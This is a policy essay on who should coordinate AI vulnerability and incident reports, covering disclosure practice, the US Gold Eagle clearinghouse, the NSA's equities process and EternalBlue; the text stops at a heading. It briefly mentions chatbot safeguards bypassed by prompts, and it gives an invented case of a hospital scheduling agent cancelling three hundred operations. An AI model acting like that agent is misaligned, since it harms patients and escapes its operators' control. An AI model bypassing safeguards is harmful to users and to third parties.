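# Who should coordinate AI vulnerabilities and incidents: intelligence agencies, civilian agencies, financial authorities, standards bodies or independent centres

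## What AI vulnerability and incident coordination involves

AI vulnerability and incident coordination means receiving reports of flaws and harms involving AI, checking them, warning the people at risk and getting the cause fixed. The practice comes from software security. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports of software flaws from the people who discover the flaws to the companies that can fix them, according to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017).

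AI models have made software flaws much easier to find, but the rest of the work has not kept up. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reported that by November 2 its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to the people who maintain the code, many without that outside check, and knew of 629 patches. The number of patches will rise, since patches always trail reports, but the backlog is clearly in the steps that need people, such as reviewing and patching.

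### Three kinds of report

An AI-found software flaw is a weakness in ordinary software that someone discovered with the help of an AI model. One on Anthropic's list, in the encryption library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge the certificates that computers use to identify websites. The model may have no further role once the flaw is reported. As with a flaw found by a person, the software's maintainers can fix the code, and the people at risk are the users of every product that contains that code, most of whom have never heard of it. OpenAI also reports such flaws, under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

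An AI-system flaw is a weakness in an AI model or product, such as a chatbot whose safeguards can be bypassed with a particular prompt. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys reporting forms and proposes a common one, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This is much broader than a security bug because it covers cases where nobody is attacking anything. The person harmed may be the user, or a stranger whom the user attacks with the model's help.

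It is often unclear who can fix a flaw in an AI system. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for all users at once, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, and the same attack may work on several developers' models. Sometimes no organisation is responsible for the flaw. CERT/CC once published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors, will misread inputs crafted to fool them. CERT/CC had no obvious party to tell, because the method's inventors had no products to repair and nobody had a list of the products that relied on it.

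An AI incident is an event in which an AI system has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, such as an agent deleting a firm's customer records. The victims are particular people or companies, and the system's operator can usually act sooner than its developer. Incidents and vulnerabilities overlap, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in an AI system may cause an incident, and an investigation of an incident may reveal a flaw that nobody had reported.

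The benefits of secrecy differ between software flaws, AI-system flaws and incidents. Keeping a software flaw secret gives developers time to write and distribute a fix, though less time than it used to. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic explained that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, and that it already sees more of these rediscoveries. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026), writing for Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, added that attackers can now work backwards from a patch to the flaw almost at once. Secrecy about an AI-system flaw helps while a developer prepares a change, but where no developer can make one, it mostly keeps the people running the system from knowing about the flaw. After an incident, secrecy may protect a victim's privacy or an investigation, but it also leaves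 other operators of the same system exposed.

### The steps of coordinated disclosure

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling a product's maker about a flaw privately, and telling the public only after there is a fix or a deadline has passed. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* splits the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. A coordinator is a third party that passes reports between the finder, the makers of the affected products and the public. It works only in the middle phases. It does not find the flaw, own the code or have the power to install the fix on anyone's machine, so it achieves nearly everything by persuading others to act.

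*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) comes closest to a common government position on how to handle vulnerability reports. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency, published it on July 15, 2026 with the US National Security Agency (NSA), Japan's JPCERT/CC and the national cyber security centres of the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. It says software makers and online services should publish a policy on how outsiders can report flaws, accept reports from anyone, promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith, and reply within a set time, such as two or three business days. Makers should also let the person who found a flaw check the fix, and should search their own code for other flaws of the same class.

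The agencies oppose blanket non-disclosure agreements and "silent fixes", repairs that a maker ships without mentioning the flaw, which customers are much less likely to install. They recommend an outside coordinator for makers that lack the staff and for cases with many parties. They don't set a number of days. They also acknowledge that expectations differ for open-source maintainers, which is a large exception because Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to open-source projects. The guidance is advisory, so a maker that answers in three weeks instead of three days has only ignored a recommendation. Some law does support parts of it, and the agencies cite the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires suppliers to have a disclosure policy.

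### One flaw in forty products

An invented case shows what the steps require. Two volunteers maintain an open-source library that opens image files, and forty companies each ship a product that contains it, from a phone's photo album to a hospital's scan viewer. On Friday, January 8, 2027, an AI developer's model finds that a malformed image can make the library run an attacker's code. The developer follows the rules in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. From January 1, 2027, these rules allow 30 days before publication for high and critical flaws and 45 days for all others, down from 90.

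After a human analyst reproduces the flaw, the report goes out on Monday, January 11, with a draft patch attached. Publication is set for February 10. The rules call for an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply. Nobody replies, so the file reaches a coordinator on January 26, when half the time before publication is gone. The coordinator must first know who can change the library's code, and then persuade a volunteer with a day job to read the message. A former contributor gets the message through on January 28.

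The coordinator then validates the report. It needs to find out which versions have the flaw and whether an attacker could reach it in normal use, and it has to convince the volunteers that the report is not a false alarm. Outside firms rejected about one in seventeen of the Anthropic findings they reviewed. The severity rating can also change the publication date. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer on severity, and if the volunteers call this flaw moderate, publication is delayed until February 25. Project Zero does not adjust its deadlines for severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not whether attackers will discover it. That seems right, but an understaffed team still has to decide what to work on first. Sorting reports by validity, duplication and urgency is called triage.

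On January 29 the coordinator finds a duplicate report. Nine days earlier, a student's AI agent had crashed one of the forty products, and the student had reported it to that product's maker as a fault in the product. Only a close comparison of the two crashes shows that both come from the same lines of the library. The coordinator must now persuade the student, who has no obligation to cooperate, to keep to the same publication date. Duplicates can also confuse the official record. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 briefly had two identifiers, according to CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*. This duplicate is also worrying because two people found the flaw independently within two weeks, and a third may have found it too.

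Finding every affected maker is difficult. By February 2 the coordinator has identified thirty-one of the forty makers from public lists of components and the volunteers' memory. It does not know about the other nine, which copied the code into their products years ago and kept no record. CERT/CC warns that a coordinator in this position is almost certain either to miss somebody downstream or to have some makers ready to release while others are still catching up. In this case one party writes the fix and the others adopt it. Coordination is harder when many makers have each built the same fault into their own code, because each must write a separate fix. CERT/CC once found such an error in more than 23,000 Android apps and dealt with thousands of makers.

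The thirty-one now have to agree to an embargo, a period in which those who know of the flaw keep it private. Every maker wants to hear early, but CERT/CC notes in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure*, and the five agencies repeat, that the chance of a leak rises with each extra party told and each extra week. So the coordinator must know each maker's release schedule and its record of keeping flaws private. CERT/CC acknowledges that coordinators sometimes leave out a maker they cannot trust to cooperate. That maker's customers then wait longer for protection.

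By February 4 the volunteers have reworked the draft patch, and it passes their tests. They want to release it that evening, but their code is public, so attackers could learn about the flaw from the patch and use it against products that have not yet adopted the fix. The coordinator has to persuade them to wait. On February 9, nineteen of the thirty-one makers are ready. Anthropic's rules allow 14 more days when a maintainer is making progress, and the coordinator persuades the developer to grant them, which moves publication to February 24. If anyone had seen real attacks in the meantime, the target would have shrunk to seven days.

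The flaw also needs a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, the shared public scheme for identifying known software flaws. Security teams use the number to match a warning to the software they run, and CISA and its partners describe CVE records as a prerequisite for the US government's response. The agencies would prefer the maker to assign the number, but the volunteers have no authority to do so, so the coordinator assigns it on February 22. To do this, the coordinator must know the root cause and the exact range of affected versions. It asks both finders to use only that number.

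On February 24 everyone publishes together. The coordinator's notice names the affected products and versions, the fix, any temporary protections and, with their permission, the people who found the flaw. Twenty-seven products have an update ready and four do not. The nine makers nobody could reach beforehand learn of the flaw from the public notice, at the same time as any attacker who reads it. The coordinator still has to press these nine, and the makers of the four products without an update, for a fix or at least a workaround.

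Finders disagree about whether to withhold technical details after a patch. Anthropic would normally hold back the full details for another 30 days, in this case until March 26, so that users can install the update. Silvanovich announced on November 13, 2026 that Google's Project Zero was abandoning its own version of that pause, calling it a "false sense of secrecy". Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw has been fixed, and the deadline drops to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The makers it consulted had warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and that some companies would stop trying to meet the deadline. How much a pause after a patch helps depends on how many attackers can already reconstruct a flaw from its fix, but neither Anthropic nor Google supported its choice with figures.

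### When the harm has already happened

Suppose that on the same January 11 an AI scheduling agent at a hospital cancels three hundred operations. Somebody has to stop the agent, restore the bookings and warn other hospitals that use the same product, probably before anyone understands what went wrong. There is no attack to prevent or publication date to negotiate, but somebody must then look for the cause, using records that the hospital or its supplier may overwrite within days.

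A coordinator here needs different facts. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to act on a report they need to know the model, its version, the product or channel through which people reached it, and the location, since local law may apply. The coordinator also has to persuade different people, including the hospital's managers, who answer to patients, and a supplier whose lawyers may advise it to say little. If the cause is a flaw in the AI system, that part of the case can go through the disclosure steps above. But the cause may equally be a careless setting or a member of staff who approved the wrong thing, in which case other hospitals need an account of the mistake.

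Legal duties also apply sooner. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which covers serious incidents, as a sign that governments are starting to make incident reporting compulsory. A legal duty brings in reports that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. It can also make companies more guarded, because those reporting to an authority that can penalise them have reason to send only what the law requires.

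### Why the host matters, and how to compare hosts

Most reporting is still voluntary. CISA (2025) published a playbook to guide industry partners who choose to share information about AI incidents and flaws in AI systems. Because reporting is optional, a company or researcher will think about where a report might end up before submitting it. That depends on the coordinator's host, which is the organisation that houses the coordinating work and that its staff answer to.

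On February 5, the coordinator in the library case holds a working demonstration of an attack, a list of the products it works on, and notes on which makers have fallen behind. A defender would use this file to protect a network, and a regulator could use it to ask the slow makers to explain themselves. A prosecutor might ask how the student came to be testing somebody else's product. The five agencies recommend promises of legal protection because researchers have faced threats over good-faith work. A spy could use the same file to break into any foreign ministry that uses one of the unrepaired products.

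Six kinds of organisation are plausible hosts:

- An intelligence agency, such as the NSA, watches foreign attackers closely, and by the account of NSA (2026) it both gathers foreign signals intelligence and defends national security systems.
- A civilian security agency, such as CISA, has no spying mission and already coordinates disclosure for products that include medical devices and industrial controls.
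- A financial authority, such as the US Treasury, looks after the stability of banks and payments, and the Treasury also leads Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse for AI-found flaws that Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, described at its launch in July 2026.
- A standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes the definitions and test methods that everyone else relies on.
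- An independent response centre, such as CERT/CC, works outside the government and can neither fine nor prosecute anyone.
- An industry-run centre, such as WaterISAC for water utilities, belongs to the companies it serves.

The possible hosts differ on four tests. Trust is whether finders and makers believe the host will use a report only for repair. Speed is the number of days from the first report to a fix on users' machines, including any delay before the coordinator is told, which was fifteen days in the library case. Secrecy barriers are rules that stop a host's staff from telling a maker or the public what they know, such as classification or confidentiality duties. A coordinator that could speak only to vetted domestic firms could not have reached all thirty-one makers. Willingness to share is what companies do in practice. It depends partly on trust, but a company that fully trusts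 a host may still withhold a report because its lawyers see a risk, because the form takes an afternoon, or because it got nothing useful back last time.

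## The American clearinghouse of 2026 and the agencies behind it

The United States chose a financial authority, the Treasury, to lead its clearinghouse for AI-found software flaws, even though CISA already had a programme for coordinated disclosure. The decision took about two months, from April to June 2026, and seems to have depended more on personalities than on any comparison of possible hosts.

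### How the Treasury came to lead

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model able to find weaknesses in all the major operating systems and browsers. The company said similar technology could be widespread within six to 18 months. Anthropic let only a small group of researchers and companies use the model, and banks, regulators and government agencies soon asked for access so they could repair their own networks first.

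The job of organising the federal response went to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Congress created that post in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across the government from inside the White House. Cairncross had been a Republican Party executive and the head of a foreign aid agency, and had little experience of cybersecurity. In Politico's *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross is leading the effort* (2026), four serving officials and five industry representatives, all anonymous, said they feared he lacked the expertise and urgency for the job. His office sent companies a list of questions that included "What is the most effective role for the government?" Three of the officials said other agencies had objected so strongly to the first draft of an executive order that the drafters had to start again.

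Anonymous officials are not neutral witnesses in a dispute over who is in charge, and the White House said Cairncross was "doing excellent work". But Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026) also described departures and falling morale in the director's office, partly because of misgivings about its handling of AI. Politico's sources said the office had roughly three dozen people, compared with nearly 100 under President Biden. The president's budget provided for 85, so many of the posts may have been empty.

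CISA would normally have had a central role, but it had no Senate-confirmed leader and had lost many staff. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the agency had a secondary role. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, joined the early calls with technology companies but had little influence on what followed, according to one of Axios' sources.

That left an opening for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to whom Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, had complained about the speed of the government's response. Bessent then pushed for an executive order, reportedly because he was concerned that Cairncross was moving too slowly (Frazier, 2026, *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*). President Trump withdrew the draft hours before a planned signing ceremony, without warning either Bessent or Cairncross. David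 Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, had reportedly argued that the leading developers were already cooperating with the government and that the order might slow American companies while they held only a narrow lead over China.

Frazier's article appeared on the afternoon of June 2 and described the order as on the back burner. Trump signed it the same day.

Frazier traces part of the trouble to the design of the director's office. Congress told the director to coordinate other departments but gave the office little power over them, so the director's influence depends on access to the president. According to Politico, Cairncross had that access through the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, while two more experienced predecessors had sometimes struggled to be heard. He still lost the lead, and the Treasury got the clearinghouse because its secretary wanted action and the usual agency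 was weak. The choice is therefore poor evidence that a finance ministry is the best host.

### What the order requires

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days to form "an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The secretary must do so "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. The Treasury therefore has to consult these officials but does not need their consent.

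The order gives the clearinghouse three tasks:

- It "coordinates and deconflicts scanning for software vulnerabilities", so that several teams do not search the same code while nobody searches the rest.
- It "discovers and validates such vulnerabilities", which makes it a finder of flaws as well as a recipient of reports.
- It "coordinates and prioritizes remediation and distribution of vulnerability patches", which covers choosing what to fix first and getting the fixes to users.

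The power to discover flaws is unusual for a coordinator. Coordinators like CERT/CC mostly handle flaws found by other people, who can publish if the work drags on. Officials told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Mythos, to search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. When the government finds a flaw itself, no outside researcher sets a deadline for disclosure, and Section 2(d) sets none for telling the product's maker. The section also has no rule about what the agencies may do with the flaw in the meantime.

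All this is to happen "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure". No company has to join, report a flaw or install a patch. In the same month, however, the administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later, as The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported.

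The order gives the NSA only a consulting role on the software flaws that AI models find, but more authority over the models themselves. Under section 3, the NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

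The order depends on existing appropriations, and the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### From intake to disclosure

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days after the deadline for forming it. It said the clearinghouse had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws from across industries. A senior official told reporters that engineers from government and industry would together rank and fix the flaws. The Record reported that the part that sends flaws to affected companies without leaks was still under construction, which is a large gap for a coordinator because the embargo depends on it.

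A month later, in a fact sheet of August 14, CISA gave a narrower and more useful description of Gold Eagle, calling it "a software capability" for the "ingestion, validation, and deduplication of AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". That means the software takes in reports in bulk, checks whether the flaws are real and merges reports of the same flaw. Reports that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure then open a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE) (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). VINCE is an online workspace where the finder, the makers and the coordinator can exchange messages about a flaw.

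Several reports confused Gold Eagle with VINCE, which has been in use since 2020. CyberScoop described VINCE as a new platform that officials had developed with Carnegie Mellon, and both CyberScoop and The Record spelled it "VINTS", apparently from hearing it on the press call. The law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) gives the clearest account, describing Gold Eagle as a separate, new platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. The login page for CERT/CC's *VINCE* supports the view that VINCE is the older system, since it presents VINCE as CERT/CC's own, with the line "Sponsored by CISA" and no mention of the Treasury.

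In the invented case of the image library, software that compares thousands of crashes could have matched the student's report to the AI developer's in minutes, but only if it had both. The student wrote to the product's maker, so Gold Eagle would have seen the report only if the maker passed it on. Gold Eagle would also have done little about the nine makers that nobody could trace.

### Who does the work

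Accounts disagreed about who was in charge of Gold Eagle. The Record wrote that the Treasury housed it, and CyberScoop wrote that the Treasury would manage it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, listed the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), summarising a Nextgov report, said the administration had not specified who would oversee daily operations.

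SC Media's version fits the official texts best. Section 2(d) of the order makes the Treasury responsible for forming the clearinghouse, and neither the order nor the July announcement names a daily operator. Later evidence suggests CISA does much of the routine handling. CISA said in August that it was helping to run the clearinghouse. According to a federal notice to transit agencies, relayed in APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026), CISA reviews and processes the reports. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* gives an email address where water utilities can apply to join directly, and the address appears to belong to CISA's parent department.

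The Treasury's own contribution is less clear. It is responsible for the project and brings in the banks, which K&L Gates expected to be among the first companies Gold Eagle approached. In the public descriptions, the Treasury has no technical role in handling reports.

The Pentagon's role is also vague. The White House named it as a partner, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "a wartime footing" for patching. The July announcement does not mention the NSA, so the agency's only publicly known role is the consultation that section 2(d) requires. The NSA may well do more in practice, since it has the staff and the knowledge of foreign attackers.

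Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped the government build the intake platform, and its CERT/CC runs VINCE. According to an older CERT/CC FAQ, VINCE supports a single coordinator role, which CERT/CC holds. If that is still true, the person who contacts a software maker about a Gold Eagle flaw will usually work for a university.

This chain of authority is awkward because the institute is a federally funded research centre sponsored by the Pentagon. Such centres must be objective and free of conflicts of interest, which gives companies a reason to trust them with secrets. But K&L Gates points out that they may work for other agencies, such as the Treasury, only under limited legal authorities, and that they must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. A company that reports a flaw to a civilian clearinghouse may reasonably want to know how much of the file the Pentagon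 can see.

### What it leaves out, and what it has done

The older channels remain in use alongside Gold Eagle. In guidance quoted in the Wiley alert, CISA tells people making ordinary disclosures to "continue to use VINCE". A company under attack must use the existing channels for reporting incidents. Section 2(d) is about software vulnerabilities. It does not mention chatbots whose safeguards fail or harm caused by an AI system, so it would not help the hospital whose scheduling agent cancelled three hundred operations.

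The government does not appear to have published any figures on what Gold Eagle has received, confirmed or fixed. The White House gave none at the launch, and press coverage in August and November added none. The White House also did not name the participating companies, though Anthropic said it would take part and WaterISAC says it is involved. Anthropic's public tally of its own findings shows where reports pile up. Without similar figures from Gold Eagle, outsiders cannot tell whether it has shortened the time to a fix.

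### The critics and the government's answers

A month after the launch, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive asked security specialists for their views on Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding-security firm Corridor, saw "no need for the government to step in here". Companies had already started their own schemes, such as Akrites at the Linux Foundation and Athena, which the software firm Chainguard runs with partners including JPMorgan Chase and Cisco. CISA replied that Gold Eagle would supplement such efforts, not replace them. That is partly a fair answer, but it leaves someone who finds a flaw with more places to report it and no order in which to try them. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects people to go to Gold Eagle when they know a flaw "needs national coordination", but not to think of it first.

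The specialists also doubted that the government had picked the right tasks. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and has long worked on disclosure, said that coordinating scans "only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers outside the scheme will go on searching whatever they like. Lorenc thought the worry about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because users of the newest models had become better at filtering them. Anthropic's figures partly support this, since outside firms rejected few of its findings. But those findings came from a leading developer with strong reason to be careful, and a clearinghouse that takes reports from many organisations will receive a higher share of false ones.

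Fixing flaws is the harder problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that better sorting "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" for repairs. Krell noted that federal agencies were already missing mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws on CISA's list of more than 1,600 that attackers are known to use. The government's best answer is the joint team of engineers it promised in July, which could directly relieve volunteer maintainers, but the government has not said how large the team is.

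Moussouris saw "real value" in a well-run clearinghouse that checked reports before they reached maintainers and sent fixes to everyone affected, but she had doubts about capacity. In July Luta Security compared a disclosure programme without the internal means to process reports to "an organism without a digestive system". In August Moussouris said that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero, of the Software Engineering Institute, said that automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports before they reached CERT/CC. This should help with sorting, but it would save less time on the persuasion that took up much of the library case.

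Collecting unfixed flaws in one place also makes that place worth attacking. Moussouris called it "a juicy target", and the Congressional Research Service had raised a similar concern in July. The official assurance about preventing leaks covered how flaws are sent to companies, not break-ins. In late November, Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported an incident at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The bureau has no known part in Gold Eagle, but the incident won't reassure companies deciding whether to hand over flaws they cannot yet fix.

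Companies have legal worries too. A lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that a bank's reports could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that the government had given little detail about how it would protect companies that volunteered information.

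The bluntest comments were about the Treasury leading the clearinghouse. Moussouris said the department had neither the mission nor the relationships for this work, while researchers and software makers had trusted CERT/CC for decades. Stamos wanted the government to restaff CISA and go back to the system it already had. CISA replied that it was helping to run the clearinghouse, which partly supports the criticism, since people with experience are doing much of the work under a department that lacks it. That arrangement may be workable, but a decision on priorities could pass through the Treasury, CISA and a university before anyone contacts a maintainer.

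### The change of leadership in November

Cairncross left on November 19, after a week of failures at Microsoft, several banks and the air traffic control system that officials said were not cyberattacks. According to Hanson (2026), in *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*, two sources called the exit amicable, but two White House officials said that Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, had forced Cairncross out for lacking cyber credentials. Cairncross's influence had depended on the trust of Wiles, who was no longer chief of staff. Frazier had described a very similar weakness in June.

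Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is Cairncross's acting replacement. Cameron and Volz (2026) reported in *Top White House Cybersecurity Official Steps Down*, for the *New York Times*, that in October Trump had made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his lead adviser on AI, and that Cairncross seemed increasingly sidelined after that. Section 2(d) still gives the Treasury the lead, but the White House officials closest to the subject now come from defence and intelligence. Federal News Network reported that the White House was reorganising its cyber structure again.

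Two of the three offices that the Treasury must consult about Gold Eagle went into December without a confirmed head. Hours before Cairncross's exit, Trump's nominee to run CISA, Michael LoSapio, refused to tell senators who had won the 2020 election. Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that two senators, one from each party, then said they would place holds on the nomination. Davies's post also needs Senate confirmation, and Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

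## The case for an intelligence agency

The NSA has only an advisory role in Gold Eagle, but based on technical skill, it probably has the best claim of any federal agency to run it. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, which gives it a reason to leave some flaws unfixed. The case for putting it in charge therefore depends on whether rules can control that conflict of interest.

### What the NSA could bring

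Horizon places technical experts in federal offices, and its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* ranks the NSA's technical staff among the strongest in government. CISA looks weak by comparison. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the White House wanted to cut another $700 million from its budget. An industry source told Axios in May that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know who to share threat intelligence with.

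The agency's defenders put at least as much weight on what it learns from spying. People who watch foreign hackers and break into similar networks know which flaws attackers use, which would be very useful for triage. Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, told a security conference in January 2016 that state hackers rarely need secret flaws, because they can usually get in through patience and unpatched systems. In the image-library case, evidence of real attacks would have cut the deadline to seven days, and the NSA is more likely than anyone else to have such evidence early. But classification might stop it from telling the two volunteers why they had to hurry.

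The NSA also has buildings, networks and vetted staff meant for keeping secrets, which would help protect a store of unfixed flaws. It has standing with the White House. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models".

Since 2020 the NSA has run a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where its analysts can work with companies outside its classified headquarters. Firms with Pentagon contracts can get free services there, including a filter that blocks connections to known malicious addresses, scans of their internet-facing systems, and threat intelligence. The AI Security Center, which the NSA announced in September 2023, is part of the same operation. In a memorandum of June 2026, the president told it to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. According to Horizon, that could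 mean attacking a company's AI system to test it, helping to vet employees, securing data centres and doing research that companies could not do alone. Axios' *AI+ Government* gave October as the deadline for a partnership programme between the leading AI developers and the national security agencies, which would also share threat intelligence. The arrangement may change, because the NSA planned to reorganise itself from October into five centres, including new ones for AI, China and cyber, according to Nextgov/FCW.

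This offer is useful to a defence contractor or a large AI developer, but it does little for two volunteers with an image library, who have no Pentagon contract and no model to protect.

The best public example of the NSA acting as a defender came on January 14, 2020, when Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the agency had found and privately reported. Unusually, the NSA allowed Microsoft to name it as the source. Windows 10 did not fully check digital certificates that used elliptic-curve cryptography, a common method of proving identity online, so an attacker could make malware look like a program from a trusted company or imitate a secure website. Researchers published working attacks within about two days, while CISA gave civilian agencies ten business days to patch.

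A flaw like that would have been useful to spies, so the NSA gave up something valuable by disclosing it. But the public does not know how long the agency had known about it, and we cannot tell from a disclosure it chose to publicise how it handles the other flaws it finds.

### Two jobs that need opposite things

If a foreign ministry and an American hospital run the same software, an unfixed flaw in it helps the NSA spy on the ministry but leaves the hospital open to attack.

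In December 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about NSA surveillance, a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the agency's defensive arm into a separate organisation. The NSA instead merged its defensive and spying staff in 2016, arguing that each learned from the other. In 2019 it created a separate cybersecurity directorate, but kept it under the NSA's director. The argument for the merger is also the argument for having the NSA host the coordination of AI vulnerabilities and incidents, and it's a reasonable one. But the same sharing means that a company's flaw report can inform an attack, and the company has no way of checking whether it did.

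Suspicion of the NSA could therefore deter people from sending it reports, even if it never misused one. A German maker of hospital scan viewers would have little reason to tell an American spy agency about unfixed flaws in its products. Some American companies are wary too. Horizon notes that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency, not the NSA, to evaluate advanced models. That dispute was about testing models, so it is only indirect evidence about flaw reports.

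### How the equities process works

The US government manages this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide together whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests. The White House published the charter in November 2017, and it sets out these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The NSA runs the secretariat.
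2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If an agency objects, the specialists have seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. The Equities Review Board, which draws on ten departments and agencies, decides the cases that remain. Its members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what intelligence it could produce, and how its use might hurt American companies or alliances. They try to reach consensus and vote if they can't.
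5. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The board includes the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, so the intelligence agencies do not decide alone. This safeguard takes time. Suppose a government team had found the image-library flaw on January 26. If one agency objected and everyone used the full time allowed, the agencies would reach a compromise on February 12 and the volunteers would hear about the flaw by February 24, the day everyone published in the original case.

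The charter exempts flaws that security researchers or incident responders find and intend to disclose quickly, so most reports to a coordinator should never enter the process. A much less reassuring exemption covers flaws that the government obtained under a nondisclosure agreement or from some foreign partners. The charter presumably covers flaws that Gold Eagle itself finds, but section 2(d) of the June executive order does not mention the process.

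### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It could take over a machine without the user clicking on anything. Nakashima and Timberg of the *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Some officials had worried that the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret, but former employees said the intelligence gathered with the tool was exceptional. An early version of the equities process existed for most of that time, but it is not publicly known whether the flaw went through it.

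In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established how the group got them. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the Windows flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, and on May 12 ransomware called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments, according to the National Audit Office. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted most of the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea.

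The NSA is only partly to blame. A patch had been available for two months, but the affected hospitals had not installed it or were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. Still, a warning in 2012 would have given them five years to fix their computers instead of two months, and many of the computers they bought in that time would have come with the fix installed.

Secrecy had also failed before the Shadow Brokers appeared. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used closely related NSA tools by March 2016, perhaps after capturing them during an NSA attack. This weakens the argument from secure facilities, because even if the host keeps its files secure, targets may learn about a flaw when the host's colleagues use it in operations.

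### The NSA's reply

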